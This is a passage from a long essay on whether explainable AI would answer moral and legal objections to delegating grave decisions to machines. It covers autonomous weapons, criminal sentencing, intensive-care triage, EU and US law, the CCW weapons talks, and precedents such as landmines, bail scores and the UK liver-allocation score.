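Interpretability would not answer the comparison with the sociopath. He too stops shooting when he sees raised hands, and a causal account of his behaviour would mention them, but he does not care that it would be wrong to go on. A consideration can affect what a system does without being the system's own reason for doing it. A smoke alarm, for example, responds to smoke, which is a good reason to leave the building, but the alarm does not itself have a reason for ringing.

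The main question is what else having a reason requires. On a functional view, an internal state is a belief if it plays the right part in a larger system. Engineers might find that the same signal in the drone responds to raised hands, a white flag and a radio message, that it changes with new evidence, and that the system weighs it against other considerations. On this view, that would be evidence that the drone has something like a belief that the man is surrendering. It would show less about whether the drone treats his surrender as a moral reason, but researchers could investigate that too.

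On a different view, having moral reasons requires conscious experience, such as a felt sense that killing would be wrong. A complete causal account of the drone would not show whether it has such experience, because people who accept the same causal facts can still disagree about which systems are conscious. No discovery about the machine's workings could then settle the objection, which also makes the objection very hard to test. We assume that other people, including soldiers, have moral reasons because they are like us and can tell us about them, not because we have looked inside their brains.

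A defender of the drone can also deny that it needs reasons of its own. Nobody objects to bullets for lacking reasons, and if the commander sends the drone for good reasons, perhaps hers are enough. Purves and colleagues would answer that a bullet does not select its target. They accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to spare civilians would face a moral objection that an ordinary one does not, because it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons. They do not conclude that armies should keep to ordinary mines, since other considerations matter too. Likewise, they regard their objection to autonomous weapons as strong, but think a large reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

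### Whether dignity can support a ban

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose criticism Sharkey reports, complains that people use "dignity" for the whole of morality or simply to express revulsion. He would reserve the word for a few basic individual rights, including rights not to suffer severe humiliation, to have a minimum of freedom and quality of life, and not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends. He denies that an autonomous weapon demeans civilians just by being autonomous. But he accepts that it can cause them such dread that their lives fall below this minimum, and he lists inscrutability and unpredictability among the causes. Explanation could therefore reduce this harm if civilians learned when the weapon would fire and could rely on what they learned. However, missiles and drones under human control also cause dread.

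Sharkey agrees that autonomous weapons offend against human dignity, but she argues that other weapons do too, and that people disagree too much about what dignity means for the case against autonomous weapons to rest on it alone. She supports a ban and finds the technical argument for it most convincing. Machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters, and they lack the understanding of people's actions and intentions that this requires. She also sees no good reason to expect that they will acquire moral understanding. But a weapon that passed demanding tests, and whose workings supported the results, would weaken the technical argument, while it might not weaken a claim about dignity. Campaigners who want a ban that no invention could undermine therefore have a reason to keep appealing to dignity, despite its vagueness.

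Kahn uses dignity to argue in the other direction. On his standard, a weapon shows basic respect for dignity if it acts as a responsible combatant would. The attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from civilians, not target civilians, and minimize incidental harm to them. He imagines an officer who must capture a position and whose only available soldiers would probably attack civilians. If she has an advanced autonomous weapon that would not, he thinks she may use it, and that she must use it if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on other civilians.

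Kahn grants for the sake of argument that using the weapon expresses contempt for the enemy soldiers it kills. He gives basic dignity, which concerns people's most fundamental abilities to direct their own lives, priority over less basic kinds. Failing to protect civilians threatens basic dignity, but he thinks contempt for a combatant does not by itself prevent the combatant from living his life. Kahn admits that he states this ranking rather dogmatically, and opponents need not accept it. Slavery, one of his own examples of an attack on basic dignity, wrongs people partly by expressing contempt for them.

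Kahn's standard concerns what the weapon does, so an opaque weapon could meet it. Explanation would matter only as evidence that the weapon will keep acting responsibly in untested situations. Kahn wrote in 2022 that there were few if any situations in which one could expect such weapons to consistently outperform conscientious, well-trained soldiers.

### The dispute between Heller and his critics

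Heller (2023) traced nearly every critique of autonomous weapons to the idea that the weapons are unacceptable because they are not human. He argued that humans are the problem, since fear, anger and bias lead them to break the laws of war. Schwarz and Renic replied in 2025 that soldiers are flawed, but that killing has moral meaning only for human beings. Someone who programs a weapon in advance does not know exactly what it will do, they argued, so programming it is not the same as deciding to kill at the moment of attack. They also questioned his evidence, including a figure of nearly 95% accuracy in detecting weapons, which came from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels.

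Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replied that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon would follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks weapons could meet this standard soon at sea and in the air, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. He added that the central rules mostly depend on visible signs, such as a uniform or raised hands, so following them does not constantly require insight into other minds. On compassion, he argued that sparing people whom one may lawfully kill has unintended consequences that are more likely to make war less humane. He asked his critics how a machine's failure to understand death would lead to more violence.

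The question is fair if the purpose of keeping humans in charge is to reduce violence, which both sides say they want. It doesn't address the view that a killing can be wrong even when it increases nobody's suffering. But people who hold that view have to accept that a ban may lead to more deaths. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation and the drone would kill four, six more civilians would die under a ban, and it is not obvious that the dignity of enemy fighters can justify that to them. Heller's position has a weakness too, because it depends on comparing error rates that are hard to establish for soldiers, let alone for future machines. Explanations of the machines' decisions could help with that comparison, but they would not persuade anyone who rejects it.

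### Judgment by a fellow human

Heyns thinks people should continue to decide sentences in court. He writes that judges can use computers to inform themselves, but that people would still regard justice as a human affair even if lawyers could not tell a computer's rulings from a judge's. This mainly describes what people accept now, which may change. An argument for keeping human judges has to explain what the woman convicted of robbery would lose if a computer sentenced her.

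One answer is that a sentence expresses blame, and the judge delivers it on behalf of a community that she and the woman both belong to. A system can print the same words, but it has never had to obey the law or been afraid of a man with a knife. If blame has to come from someone who shares the rules and could break them, explaining how the system works would not enable it to blame her. A court could reply that the community expresses blame through its laws and only uses the system to apply them, much as an army might call the drone its commander's tool.

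Mercy fits a courtroom better than a battlefield, because a defendant can speak, her lawyer can plead for her, and there is time to listen. Suppose that six years is a fair sentence, but she looks after a sick parent who will probably die before she is released. A judge may decide to give her less than she deserves. Mercy in the strict sense is a response to one person, who has no right to it. Developers could program the system to take a year off carers' sentences, but that would be a rule, and the next carer could claim the same reduction.

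Mercy can also be unfair because it is discretionary. A judge may feel more sympathy for defendants who remind her of her own children, and anyone who values equal treatment may prefer a system without sympathy. One compromise would let the system set the maximum sentence and allow a judge to reduce it but never raise it. The judge would then need an explanation of how the system reached its figure. If it has already taken six months off because of the sick parent, and she cannot see this, she may reduce the sentence again for the same hardship. This arrangement would preserve mercy, but not full judgment by a fellow human, because the machine's figure would stand whenever the judge did nothing.

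Making a system easier to explain could also make it treat people less individually. Heyns compares programming a weapon to mandatory death sentences, where the legislature settles the penalty before anyone knows the case. A short table of points for sentencing has a milder version of the same fault. A neural network could respond to many more details of a defendant's life, but would be harder to follow. Someone who objects that machines ignore what is particular about a defendant may therefore have a stronger objection to the readable system than to the opaque one.

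### Diagnosis and the intensive-care bed

The demand for a fellow human looks much weaker in diagnosis. Mercy cannot change whether a tumour is malignant. Diagnosis does not involve blaming the patient or ranking him against anyone else, and laboratory machines have long tested patients' blood without offending their dignity. The patient may well want a person to tell him the result and help him decide what to do, but a hospital can provide that even if a machine reads the scan. Heyns's objection to weapons does not easily apply to diagnosis either. He distinguishes a weapon, which people design to kill, from a driverless car, whose makers try to avoid the deaths it causes, and medical software is more like the car.

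Allotting the single intensive-care bed is closer to sentencing. The system compares two patients, and one may die because the other ranked higher. The family of the lower-ranked patient may feel that his life was rated as worth less by a formula. They may also want to plead for him, as the lawyer does for the woman being sentenced. But a judge can show her mercy without sending anyone else to prison, whereas a doctor who gives way to one family takes the bed from the other patient. Fairness may require the doctor to resist such appeals, so the system's lack of mercy is a weaker objection here than in court.

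Many people would think a lottery a respectful way to choose between patients with equal claims, even though it cannot understand death or listen to anyone. If they are right, dignity does not require a human to make every choice about who lives. Unlike a lottery, the hospital's system ranks the patients, so the dignity objection to it must then be mainly about the grounds for the ranking.

Interpretability can reveal the grounds for a decision. If a causal account shows that one patient got the bed because he was more likely to recover, the other patient's family can still dispute the rule, but the hospital has not declared their relative's life less valuable. If it shows that the system favoured patients who had cost the hospital less in the past, the family has good reason to feel insulted, and engineers know what to remove. Someone who believes that only a human being may make such a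 choice would still object, but would also have to object to choosing by lottery.

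## What laws and treaty drafts require: an explanation, a human decision, or both

Lawmakers have already had to choose which of these objections to act on. Some rules require whoever uses an automated system to explain its decisions, and a fully explained system would satisfy them. Others require a person to make the decision, even if the system can be fully explained. Which kind of rule lawmakers choose is some evidence of what institutions object to, although lawmakers also have other motives, such as making sure someone can be held legally liable.

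### European data protection and the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has one rule about explanations and another about human decisions. Under Article 15, people can ask an organisation what it does with their data. If it makes automated decisions about them, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Experts still debate what that phrase means, according to *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them.

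The EU's Court of Justice clarified Article 15 in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand to know the procedure and principles actually applied to the data to reach that result. Providing a complex formula or a description of every step in the computation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court said it might be enough to tell the customer the extent to which different data would have changed the outcome.

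The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. If this standard covered the robbery case, the court could not meet it by attributing the sentence to earlier convictions, since those made no difference. It would come closer by admitting that another postcode would have meant four years instead of six. Under the judgment, a company that claims a trade secret must also show the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

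Douglas, a biomedical ethicist, thinks that only models people can read directly, the kind Rudin recommends, can satisfy a right to explanation. He would limit full automation to these models, and even with them he would not automate predictions about people's choices, such as whether a defendant will reoffend.

Article 22 is different because no explanation satisfies it. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. The exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data, such as the choice between two intensive-care patients. The hospital would need explicit consent, which an unconscious patient can't give, or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

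Since the Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, it has also been harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having a person merely pass on the machine's verdict. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, prison terms recommended by a machine may still count as automated decisions if a judge approves sixty of them in a morning. Criminal courts, however, come under a separate directive, which lets national law authorise automated decisions if the person affected can obtain human intervention. Military operations fall outside both laws.

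The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains both kinds of rule. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers listed high-risk uses, including helping judges apply the law and sorting patients in emergency care. It does not cover diagnostic software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a defendant may have a right to an explanation under Article 86 while a patient whose scan was read by such software does not.

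Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, guard against overreliance, and override or stop it. The purpose of explanation here is to help people control the system. The article does not require a person to make every decision, although the Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but should not replace them. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a military drone.

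Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as those in courts, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the high-risk rules apply.

### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

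American courts have dealt with a similar problem under the constitutional right to due process. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, charges that arose from a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal record and interview answers. The judge mentioned Loomis's high-risk scores, along with other reasons, when he ruled out probation and imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

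In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not check whether his sentence rested on accurate information, because the company treated COMPAS's weighting of factors as a trade secret. He also argued that a score derived from groups of offenders denied him an individual sentence, and that the program should not have considered his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he could check his answers and the public records used for the score, that the judge had discretion to disagree with the score, and that counting sex made the predictions more accurate.

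The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the decisive factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the scores. Reports that contain the scores must include warnings that the weighting is secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies have found that they disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk, and that the tool had not been validated on Wisconsin's population.

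Disclosing the weights would have answered Loomis's first complaint and removed the need for one of the warnings. The score would still have been a prediction about a group rather than a judgment about him, so most of the conditions would make sense even if COMPAS were fully explained. The court accepted the missing explanation largely because a human judge had to give their own justification.

That solution relies on judges being able to set the score aside, but a judge who cannot see what went into it may count the same facts twice. Checking the answers in a questionnaire also does not show what the program does with them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. An opaque program can therefore make a human decision worse even when the law does not require the program to be explained.

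### Denials of care that only a clinician may make

In medicine, California's SB 1120 has barred health insurers since January 2025 from letting AI deny, delay or change care on the ground that the care is not medically necessary. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must decide whether it is necessary, after considering the recommendation of the patient's doctor and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law makes no exception for AI systems whose decisions can be explained. It also requires insurers to open their AI tools to inspection and to ensure that the tools don't rely only on group data.

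Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial an insurer makes on grounds of medical necessity. A 2025 Illinois law on mental-health care forbids licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions.

SB 1120 restricts refusals but lets insurers automate approvals, much like the insurance arrangement that Buijsman recommends. This suggests that legislators were more worried about machines withholding care than about machines making medical judgements. The law also covers only what an insurer will pay for, so it would not stop a hospital from using software to choose which of two patients gets a bed. A clinician who sees only the words "not medically necessary" may sign refusals as hastily as the officer who reviews 80 targets an hour approves strikes.

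### Four words in the weapons talks

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a text that most want. From 2024 to 2026 an expert group drafted elements for a possible agreement. The group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for human judgement and control suited to the context, and for states to ensure, through testing and training, that people understand what a weapon can and cannot do.

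A draft that the group's chair circulated in July 2026 included further requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), urged states to keep them. The arguments over these words appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic, unofficial transcripts of the September session.

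Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the four words. It argued that, before an attack, people can judge whether a weapon's effects will be lawful only if they can predict its behaviour and rely on it to behave that way. It added that investigators need traceability and explainability after an attack to establish who is accountable. Turkey noted that it is still unsettled which individual would be criminally responsible when a weapon selects and attacks a target without human intervention. The chair answered that this was why the draft contained terms such as traceability.

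Russia objected that it was unclear what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them. Turkey said that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and wanted the text to call for adequate predictability instead. The United States objected that the laws of war contain no abstract duty to understand a weapon. It was willing to accept a testing requirement if the text tied it to existing rules, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters.

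According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, a speaker from Utrecht University answered the American objection. The speaker argued that the laws of war do not name predictability as a separate requirement, but that commanders cannot weigh civilian harm or take precautions unless they can foresee an attack's effects. Britain wanted to keep explainability and drop traceability, arguing that traceability in AI mostly means reconstructing how a system reached its output, which is close to explainability.

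The revised draft of 3 September left out "explainable". Chile, Peru, Pakistan and Austria regretted the omission in the debate that followed, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States and Israel wanted to delete the whole subparagraph, including "predictable" and "traceable". Switzerland asked how an army could comply with the law if it could not predict the effects of its weapons. Pakistan said it could not see how anyone would ensure accountability without traceability.

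A speaker from Nottingham University, who wanted the word restored, defined explainability as understanding a weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions. An army might meet this modest standard through thorough testing, without a causal account of how the drone's network turned a particular image into a decision to fire, so the removed requirement would not have forced armies to use only interpretable weapons. Losing "predictable" would matter more to the man on the roof, because predictability affects whether anyone sends the drone to his town.

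The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. When the chair presented it the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the measures for reducing risk rested on a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood". He used none of the four words, and it is unclear from his summary whether "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable" were still in the report after the last night of negotiation. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

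### Human control and the proposed ban

States agreed more easily that humans must stay in control than on what control involves. According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, the Red Cross told the group that people must control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which they could do by limiting the targets, the area and the length of the operation. It said the laws of war do not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. Singapore warned that constant human control would be impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Israel said that people can exercise judgement beforehand, when they design a weapon and plan its mission.

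On this understanding, a commander could decide where and when the drone may attack and let it choose the man on the roof as its target. Heyns would not accept this. A treaty that requires "human control" may therefore still permit a good deal of delegation. Before the report was adopted, Turkey said for the record that, in its view, the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September.

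The Red Cross also proposed banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", however much control people had over them. The wording is close to that of the 1997 landmine ban. The proposal would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A tank is much less likely to become a protected object before the strike than a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which may carry only civilians the next day.

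The proposed ban depends on what triggers the weapon, so fully explaining every shot would not exempt the drone. An opaque weapon that attacked only warships could remain lawful if its users could anticipate and limit its effects.

The Red Cross gives three reasons for the ban in its working paper. First, it has difficulty imagining realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on people who are wounded or surrendering. Second, police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Third, the weapons could spread to armed groups, criminals and terrorists, who might modify or misuse them.

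Like Sharkey's technical argument, the first reason would weaken if engineers could show that a drone reliably recognised surrender. The other two would remain, because a weapon that is easy to understand can still fall into the wrong hands. None of the three is that a machine offends human dignity by choosing whom to kill, although the Red Cross also cited ethical considerations when it first recommended such a ban in 2021. Human Rights Watch, its ally in the campaign for a treaty, likewise asked states in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to keep the four words and, separately, to prohibit systems that target people.

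By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, and 70 of them were voting members of the convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The convention's Review Conference in November did not agree to start negotiations. The legal news service JURIST reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented agreement. The conference instead gave the expert group a mandate to work out an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

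### Law as evidence about morality

These rules suggest that people object to more than opacity. California requires a clinician for every denial of necessary care, and Article 22 makes human decisions the default even when the machine's logic is open to inspection. If opacity were the only objection, lawmakers would probably require explanations and then allow delegation. Rules requiring explanations and rules requiring human decisions also often appear in the same law, which suggests that legislators think they serve different purposes.

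These laws are weaker evidence than they look, because legislators wrote them for the systems they knew. A rule with no exception for fully explained AI may mean that they would reject such a system, or only that none was available. Legislators may also insist on a human because they doubt that the software is accurate, or because a professional can lose their licence. Interest groups also influence legislation. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored SB 1120, and doctors have an interest in keeping medical decisions with doctors as well as a duty to their patients.

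Suppose an insurer's system were more accurate than its physicians, explained each refusal faithfully and left the company fully liable. If California still refused to let the system decide, that would be much better evidence that legislators object to machines deciding at all than the current law is.

Gaps in the law are just as hard to interpret. The EU leaves military matters largely to its member states, so the AI Act's exemption for weapons does not mean that Europeans think the man on the roof deserves less protection than a defendant. States dropped "explainable" from the weapons draft because they could not agree on the word, though several that accepted its removal said they still wanted it.

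Even a clear rule determines only what is lawful. The Wisconsin court held that using a secret score did not violate Loomis's right to due process, but someone who believes in a moral right to explanation can accept that as a statement of American law and still think the state wronged him. The American delegation may also be correct that the laws of war contain no general duty to understand a weapon, but a commander who does not understand her weapon would still have to ask whether she should use it.

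## Transparent methods that were rejected and opaque ones that are accepted

No legislature has had to rule on a fully explained AI system, because nobody has built one. But people have long left grave decisions to devices, formulas and closed-door panels, some much easier to understand than others. In several well-known cases, people rejected transparent methods and accepted opaque ones, which suggests that opacity is not the whole objection to delegation.

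| Method | Can people see how it decides? | What happened | Main objection or reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | Yes | 122 states signed a ban in 1997 | It kills civilians as readily as soldiers |
| Mandatory death sentence | Yes | The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1976 | It ignores the individual |
| Public Safety Assessment for bail | Yes | Many courts use it, and civil-rights groups oppose it | It bases predictions on biased records |
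| UK liver-transplant score | Experts can, but most patients could not | Still in use, with changes under way | It disadvantages younger patients, who cannot appeal |
| Jury verdict without reasons | No | The European Court of Human Rights allows it | Safeguards help the accused to understand it |
| IDx-DR eye test | Only in part | The US regulator authorised it in 2018 | A trial measured its accuracy, and its maker accepts liability |

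These cases cannot measure how much transparency matters, because they differ in many other ways. A mine, for example, kills people, while an eye test refers them to a specialist. The table also leaves out transparent rules that few people mind, such as a minimum voting age, and opaque methods that people fought, such as the model used to fire teachers in Washington. It can establish only that transparency is not enough to make a method acceptable and that opacity is not always enough to rule one out. Comparisons between similar methods, such as two ways of choosing who gets a death sentence, are better evidence because fewer other things differ.

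### Landmines and mandatory death sentences

A landmine's mechanism is easy to understand. In a typical anti-personnel mine, the weight of a foot pushes down a plate, which releases a striker that sets off the charge. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans mines that people set off by stepping on them or coming near.

The campaign for the landmine treaty was mainly about indiscriminate harm. A mine explodes under a child just as it does under a soldier, and it may do so thirty years after the war ends. The ban is therefore good evidence that a weapon can be unacceptable even when we understand perfectly how it works, but it does little to show that people think automatic killing offends human dignity.

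The treaty still allows a soldier to watch a path and set off a similar charge by hand, as armies do with the Claymore mine. The explosive is much the same, but a person decides when it goes off. This exception fits the belief that a human must choose each death, but it fits concern for civilians just as well, because the soldier can see if the person on the path is a child. Not all governments have treated the ban as permanent. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they wanted the option of using mines in their defence.

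A mandatory sentence is equally easy to follow, since the conviction determines the penalty. *Woodson v. North Carolina* arose from a shop robbery in which the cashier was killed. A jury convicted James Woodson, who had stayed in the car as a lookout, of first-degree murder, and state law required a death sentence. Two of the other robbers had avoided that sentence by pleading guilty to lesser charges.

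The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. According to the leading opinion, the law treated people as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass" and left no room for anything about the offender or the crime that might call for mercy. Juries under such laws, according to the same opinion, had often refused to convict guilty people in order to spare them. Juries were still choosing who would die, but not openly, so the rule was less transparent in practice than on paper.

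Four years earlier, in *Furman v. Georgia*, the same court had struck down death sentences that juries imposed without guidance, partly because nobody could tell why they condemned a few murderers and spared most. On the day it decided *Woodson*, it upheld a Georgia law that required jurors to find at least one listed aggravating fact before imposing death but still let them show mercy. For the same penalty, the court rejected both unexplained discretion and a clear rule that excluded discretion, and accepted published criteria combined with a human decision. It treated opacity as a serious objection to a death sentence, but not the only one.

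The leading opinion in *Woodson* applied only to the death penalty. In 1991 the court upheld a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing cocaine, so a law that fixed six years for every armed robbery would very probably be constitutional. *Woodson* also has limited bearing on AI that considers personal details, such as a robber's sick parent.

### A published score for bail

The Public Safety Assessment is a points system that helps American judges decide whom to release before trial. The foundation now called Arnold Ventures developed it and publishes the weights, so defendants could check their own scores in a minute. The assessment uses nine facts, including the defendant's age, any pending charge, earlier convictions and missed court dates. On the scale that predicts new crimes, being 22 or younger adds two points and a pending charge adds three. A 21-year-old with a pending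 charge and no record therefore has five points, which convert to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

In 2018 more than 100 civil-rights and community organisations signed a statement against such scores. They argued that arrest and conviction records partly reflect whom the police choose to stop, so a score based on them carries racial inequality into new cases. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted risk scores for years, withdrew its support in 2020 for similar reasons.

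The organisations' main complaint applies to both the Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS, the secret score in the *Loomis* case. They also demanded transparency wherever courts used scores despite their objections. Publishing the weights removes the complaint about secrecy but makes the main complaint easier to prove.

Some critics object to detaining people on the basis of any prediction. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues question whether defendants should lose their freedom because of what they might do, rather than because a court has found them guilty. They add that such predictions are barely more accurate than a coin flip. Better data might make the predictions more accurate, but even an accurate prediction with a clear explanation would not be a finding of guilt.

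These critics have not persuaded most courts. New Jersey adopted the assessment in 2017, when it almost abolished cash bail, and the number of people jailed while awaiting trial fell sharply. A defendant who would otherwise stay in jail because she can't pay bail may prefer the score, whatever its faults. Judges can still disagree with the score, so the critics are opposing advice rather than full delegation.

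### The liver score

Narayanan and colleagues think organ transplants are different from bail, because somebody has to choose quickly between patients who all have reasonable claims. The UK's scheme for allocating livers is a close counterpart of the hospital with one free bed. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the scheme began in 2018 with the aims of gaining more years of life from each donated liver and reducing deaths on the waiting list. It ranks patients by a Transplant Benefit Score:

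score = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant

The calculation uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and Narayanan and colleagues report that doctors could not override it.

Both predictions stop at five years, because longer records were not readily available when the developers built the system. The calculated gain for a young patient who might live another forty years is therefore five years at most. Younger patients also tend to survive longer without a transplant, which makes their calculated gain smaller. For patients at Edinburgh's transplant unit, median predicted survival without a new liver was 263 days for those aged 60 or over and 861 days for those aged 25 to 49. With a new liver, it was about 1,600 days for both groups. The median scores were 1,317 for the older group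 and 706 for the younger. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than those over 60.

The score also had a less obvious fault. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, added cancer to the records of simulated patients with liver disease. This lowered their chance of being offered a liver, because the algorithm predicted that cancer would help them survive without a transplant. For most of the scheme's first three years, real patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. They were 58% more likely than other patients to leave the list because they had died or become too ill.

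Narayanan and colleagues point out that the score uses regression, the kind of readable model that Rudin recommends, but has separate formulas for patients with and without cancer. Each formula looked reasonable on its own, and researchers found the absurdity only by running simulated patients through both. So people can read every number in a model and still not know what results it will give.

The score was also opaque to the people whose lives depended on it. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, learned of it by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web application, built by a surgeon and his team, that let her calculate scores herself. Once she understood how the score behaved, she complained more specifically that it disadvantaged people her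 age and that she had no way to appeal.

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, without any loss of survival after transplants. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* shows a less clear improvement over a longer period. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the periods since, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that any gain came from assessing need better or from sharing livers nationally, rather than from predicting who would benefit most.

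Patient groups' demands are better evidence of what they object to than their criticism alone. In *NLOS*, PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that doctors often diagnose before the age of 40, backs the draft recommendations of a 2025 review. These include a simpler score based on need, a tool for calculating it, an immediate right of appeal, and an adjustment to how age counts. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a joint response from patient groups, also asks for peer review and open publication of the algorithm. These groups want a fairer and more visible formula, with people to correct it. The UK had already used a simpler formula based on blood tests, so ranking by calculation was not new to them.

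PSC Support does value medical discretion. Hospitals still choose who receives some livers, from donors whose hearts have stopped. The charity wants this to continue until a revised scheme has proved fair, because doctors have used this discretion to help patients whom the score neglects. In late 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) was still evaluating which changes to make after the review.

### Verdicts without reasons

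A traditional jury is more opaque than the liver score. Its members deliberate in secret and answer only "guilty" or "not guilty". In *Taxquet v. Belgium*, the European Court of Human Rights considered whether a trial decided this way can be fair. A Belgian jury had convicted Richard Taxquet of taking part in the murder of a politician, and the trial court had sentenced him to twenty years in prison. The jurors answered 32 questions about the eight defendants, only four of which concerned Taxquet, and gave no reasons.

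In Taxquet v. Belgium (2010), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that jurors need not give reasons, provided that the accused can understand the verdict in some other way. A judge can explain the law and the evidence to the jury in open court, and can ask the jurors precise questions to establish what they accepted. A right of appeal also helps. Taxquet won because the questions about him were too general to show which evidence had convinced the jury, and he could not appeal on the facts.

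The court thus accepted secret deliberation but required a substitute for the missing explanation. The woman in the robbery case could learn a good deal if the jury answered yes to "Did she hold a knife?" and "Did she threaten the shopkeeper with it?". A sentencing system could also answer precise questions, and a court could hear appeals against its decisions.

People also trust juries for reasons other than these safeguards. Jurors are ordinary citizens who swear an oath, argue with one another and could one day stand trial themselves. None of this is true of a machine, so people can accept unexplained verdicts from a jury and reject unexplained decisions from software without contradicting themselves. Juries are a counterexample to the claim that every unexplained decision about liberty is wrong, but they do not settle whether an unexplained decision by a machine is wrong.

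### A diagnosis without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, which damages blood vessels in the eye and can cause blindness. A staff member photographs the patient's retinas, and the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. No doctor has to interpret the pictures, so this is a rare example of full delegation in medicine.

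The agency relied mainly on a trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. The program correctly identified 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not. In a clinic where 240 of 1,000 patients have more than mild disease, it would miss about 30 of them and refer about 80 patients without it to a specialist. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the program's errors and carries malpractice insurance, so an injured patient knows whom to claim against.

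This supports Durán and Jongsma's view that tested reliability can justify relying on a program. But IDx-DR is only partly opaque. Its designers built separate detectors for signs that eye doctors look for, such as small haemorrhages, and combined the results, though the clinic sees only the final answer. The stakes are also fairly low. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment, and a missed case may be caught the following year. A regulator that accepts this program may still refuse to let a similar one allocate the only free intensive-care bed, where a mistake could kill a patient within hours.

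### Lavender

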